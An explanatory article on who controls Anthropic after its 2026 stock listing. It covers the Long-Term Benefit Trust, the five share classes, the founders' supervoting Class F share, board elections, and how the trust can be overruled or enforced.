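No American safety law lets officials block a release, so the people who can stop one of Anthropic's models are mostly those its charter puts in charge. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Buyers paid $83 a share and got almost no say in running the company.

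Two groups have the power that the buyers lack. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on matters put to all shareholders. The trust dates from 2023, but the founders' extra votes are new.

### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public's interests against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that this legal form did not make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to care about the public. Shareholders still chose the directors. Anthropic therefore planned for five trustees with no financial stake to elect some of the directors. It set up the trust as a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries.

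Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees were to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees have a duty similar to the directors', to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission. This duty is looser than that of OpenAI's directors, who must not consider shareholders' interests on questions of safety.

Anthropic also had to tell the trustees before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that an earlier charter gave them five calendar days to react to a transfer of half or more of the voting power. That is enough time to call a board meeting, but it only helps if the trustees' directors can win the vote.

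A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-designers called this a failsafe for shareholders. They made the required supermajority increase over time because the commitment would need to be firmer as the technology became more powerful. They described the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

### The suspicion that the trust was powerless

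Critics focused on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could judge the trust without knowing how large a supermajority was needed to overrule the trustees. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held much of the stock, they might easily reach it and overrule the trustees whenever safety became expensive. Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret for three years. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, still called the trust opaque on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed the agreement.

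The trustees were also slow to use the power they had. Vox reported in 2023 that they would elect a director that autumn, but the first director they chose, Jay Kreps, didn't join the board until around May 2024. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic had promised them a board majority by September 2027. They gained it on 14 April 2026, when they elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

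That was well ahead of the deadline, but the majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trustees and three others. loops found that the trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so during those months Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed. There is no public sign that the board ever split this way. Still, the trustees' main job is to elect directors, and leaving the decisive seat empty for over four months is a poor record.

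The documents Anthropic filed on 26 October addressed some of the criticism. Amazon and Google hold shares without a general vote, so they cannot simply outvote the trustees. The charter gives the trustees a lasting right to elect a majority of the board, which Sharma calls "substantial institutional power". But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence Claude mainly by electing directors who oversee Anthropic, although they must also approve some risk reports.

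The trust therefore has some power, at least on paper. It was reasonable to suspect otherwise while the terms were secret, and the main concern remains valid because other people can still overrule the trustees, though in a different way.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel". That description is fair, because three of the company's five share classes exist only to carry votes.

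| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company of seven founders, which has a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
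| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F became publicly known in August 2026, when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to insulate its leaders from shareholder pressure. The seven founders in the group are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth, Ben Mann, is not included, though Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

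Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its 14.6% of the company on the stock market, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had, but they would share the same 49.9% of the vote with every other Class A holder.

Employees cannot sell their Class E shares for a profit, because the shares carry no claim on the company's money. Rijo reports that employees also lose the shares if they join a competitor.

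### One vote in which everyone opposes the founders

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish more of its safety tests, and there are 10 billion Class A shares. The founders' single Class F share must make up 50.1% of the total vote. If it carries F billion votes, then

F / (F + 10) = 0.501, so F = 10 × 0.501 / 0.499, or about 10.04.

If every Class A holder supports the proposal and the founders use Class F to oppose it, the proposal fails by 10.04 billion votes to 10 billion.

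Selling more shares does not change the result. With 15 billion Class A shares, Class F would carry about 15.06 billion votes.

In practice, the founders would win by more than this because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. About a third of Anthropic's stock is Class N, so the founders have about 15% of Class A and about 57% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their share of the vote to about 52%. It would never fall below 50.1% as long as Class F exists.

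Some of the votes on donated shares may stay with the founders. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei the right to vote them, and they cannot take it back.

Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, but there are exceptions. Delaware law usually gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class in particular, so the founders could not use Class F alone to strip rights from Class A. Class A holders also decide the result if the founders cannot agree among themselves.

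### Electing the board

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders choose all three directors. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis. Investors with preferred shares had a reserved seat, held by Yasmin Razavi, but investors no longer have one.

The trustees elect the other four directors through Class T, whatever the founders want. They also have the right to a majority of the authorised seats, so the founders could not outnumber the trustees' directors by enlarging the board. But Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval. If the trustees could not get it, they would have three directors, the same number as the founders. Their majority could therefore depend on who gives that approval and how easily they can refuse.

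Suppose Dario Amodei overrules a safety team, and the four trust-elected directors vote to dismiss him as chief executive while the other three vote to keep him. He loses the job. The founders cannot remove those four directors, though they can keep him on the board. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Elon Musk this way. If one of the four seats were empty, as one was in the summer of 2026, the vote would tie three to three.

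Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the trustees. The nominations and governance committee is less independent. Although the trust is meant to be independent of management, its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement that all of that committee's members be independent. Anthropic used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, a member of management, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

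### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders decide by majority how to vote Class F. While all seven remain in the group, any four can cast the whole 50.1%, and the other three can vote only their own Class A shares. If no majority agrees, Class F follows the Class A vote. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a merger, Class F also splits 60 to 40, and so does the total. If the founders split evenly, other shareholders would therefore decide the question, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private.

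The number of founders who must agree falls as founders leave. When five remain, three are enough, and when three remain, two are enough. Two people, possibly the Amodei siblings, could therefore end up controlling the general vote, instead of seven founders checking one another.

Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This is a much clearer answer on succession than the one Musk reportedly gave OpenAI's other founders in 2017, when he suggested that control might pass to his children. An Anthropic founder's heirs may inherit valuable Class A shares, but the heirs do not count towards the three.

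Once Class F is gone, Class A holders will have the entire general vote. They will still find it hard to take over quickly, because the board will be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. KSL points out that large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. The arrangement also slows a hostile buyer, and Anthropic has often warned about AI falling into the wrong hands.

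Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trustees will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. That slightly overstates their power, because they would have no authority over strategy and shareholders would still have to approve a merger or a charter change. But the trustees alone would keep the power to elect most of the directors.

### Replacing a trustee

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. Each serves a one-year term, which the trustees can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing someone, so Daniela Amodei would normally hear about a candidate in advance. The committee has no veto under this rule, but early notice gives a founder time to object, and the trustees may prefer a candidate nobody objects to.

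The trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining. By late October he was no longer a member, and one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October.

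Half of the trustees had been in the job for less than six months when Anthropic listed its shares. They are accomplished, but new trustees depend heavily on the company to tell them what its models can do and which of its directors are competent.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The 2023 failsafe, the power to overrule the trustees, was in the separate trust agreement and not in the company's charter. The charter, loops found, said Class T would last until the trustees agreed to convert it and a supermajority of several share classes approved. Critics who had read the charter therefore still could not tell how strong the trust was.

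According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of claims about the agreement, one of two routes had a 75% threshold before November 2024. After that date, the general threshold for shareholders rose to 85%, and 75% applied only to the founders' own voting stock. These figures are not a reliable guide to the listed company's rules, because an automated summary is weak evidence for legal terms and the figures predate Class F and Class E.

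Mowshowitz claims that under the new structure the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The founders have only about 57% of the general vote, so they could not do this alone if the vote required a majority close to the old ones. To reach 85%, they would need the votes of more than half of all Class A shares besides their own, and employees are unlikely to own that many.

The claim makes more sense if employees vote separately. Class E gives them only a vote on a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Creating an employee class with no money attached would be strange unless employees' consent was needed for something important, and changing the trust is the obvious candidate. Stokel-Walker also reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that founders and employees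 can bypass the trustees, though he may make it sound easier than it is.

The protection the employees' vote gives depends partly on the majority required, but OpenAI's experience suggests that even a very high one might not be enough. At least 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return in November 2023. If Anthropic's trustees had their directors dismiss Dario Amodei and the staff reacted the same way, the employees could approve a change that would have failed at a calmer time. They would also vote without the evidence the directors had seen.

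On the other hand, founders who wanted to abandon safety for profit would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission. Those employees also own ordinary shares. They would lose their Class E vote if they left for a competitor in protest, so a founder trying to weaken the trust might want his strongest critics to resign first.

Anthropic would remain a PBC even if someone did get rid of the trust. The charter also covers the case where Class T passes to someone who does not share the mission, and KSL reports that directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Directors would therefore still have a duty to balance profit against other interests, but courts apply this duty leniently, and the trustees' right to replace directors does much more to make them take it seriously.

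### Who can enforce the trust agreement

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can go to court when trustees neglect their job. Anthropic's trust is meant to benefit humanity, but an ordinary person cannot sue under it. The agreement therefore has to state who may enforce its terms.

The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company each have a right to sue. An outside investor, or a group of them, can sue only after holding at least 10% of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for a year, and must stay above 10% until the lawsuit ends. Sharma explains that this calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

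That leaves mostly Class A shares. At the offer price, a tenth of Class A would cost roughly $90 billion, even more than the stake a shareholder needs to sue SpaceX's directors. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their Class N shares do not vote, so they presumably do not count. Someone who bought at the listing could not sue before November 2027. Selling a few shares too many during the case could end it.

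A few very large fund managers might one day hold 10% between them, but they would need to be willing to act together and have a reason to do so. If the trustees left a board seat empty for two years, it is unclear who would sue first. Anthropic could take them to court, but the directors making that decision would owe their seats to either the trustees or the founders. The founders could also sue, but an empty seat would increase their own influence. A fund manager would have to pay for a lawsuit to make Anthropic more careful, which might lower its share price.

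Sharma stresses that the 10% rule concerns only the trust agreement, and much smaller shareholders may be able to sue the directors over their duty to balance profit against other interests. But that lawsuit would be about the board's decisions and could not force the trustees to do their job properly.

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect, because California's attorney general can go to court to enforce it without owning shares. Anthropic was never a charity, so no official had the same chance to demand such an agreement.

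### Protecting the mission or protecting insiders

Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its structure protects them from investors. A hedge fund that bought every available Class A share and demanded that Anthropic stop delaying models could not elect any directors. That should make it easier to hold a model back. Supporters of founder control at other companies make much the same argument. Suppliers would still expect payment under their contracts, however the founders voted.

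Popular AI accepts that this could protect long-term research but points out that it lets a small group decide on safety and access. Investors who object can only sell their shares. Anthropic's critics could fairly add that nearly everyone in the group worked for the company before it had outside shareholders to answer to.

Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen." He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. Founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier thinks this may have given the trust either people who believe in the mission or people who find it hard to oppose their friends.

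In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School what would make a commitment to safety last when it starkly conflicts with profit. Tallarita studies companies with unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve more than their shareholders, and Anthropic is now both. The trustees' independence from money counts in the structure's favour here, because the founders and most employees would lose a fortune by backing an expensive delay and a trustee would not.

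Trustees can be financially independent and still lack expertise. Anthropic puts AI safety first among the areas of expertise it wants in trustees, and one of the first five was the safety researcher Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. None of the four trustees at the time of the listing is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than a safety body. This is a fair criticism, since the trustees must approve some risk reports. It matters less for electing directors, where being a good judge of people may be more useful than being able to evaluate a model.

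Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise both OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic's trustees, like most of Ben & Jerry's independent directors, are chosen by their colleagues, and public shareholders cannot remove them. Founders and employees might be able to overrule trustees who became foolish or were captured by a political cause, which is the best argument for the override. But the override also weakens the trustees against a popular chief executive.

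Most of the structure has not faced a real conflict. There is no publicly known case of the trustees electing a director whom the founders opposed, or of their directors outvoting the founders on a release. This could be because everyone agrees about safety, which is plausible since the founders left OpenAI partly over the subject, or because the trustees avoid candidates who would cause trouble. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the trustees do not have to explain whom they considered or why they left a seat empty.
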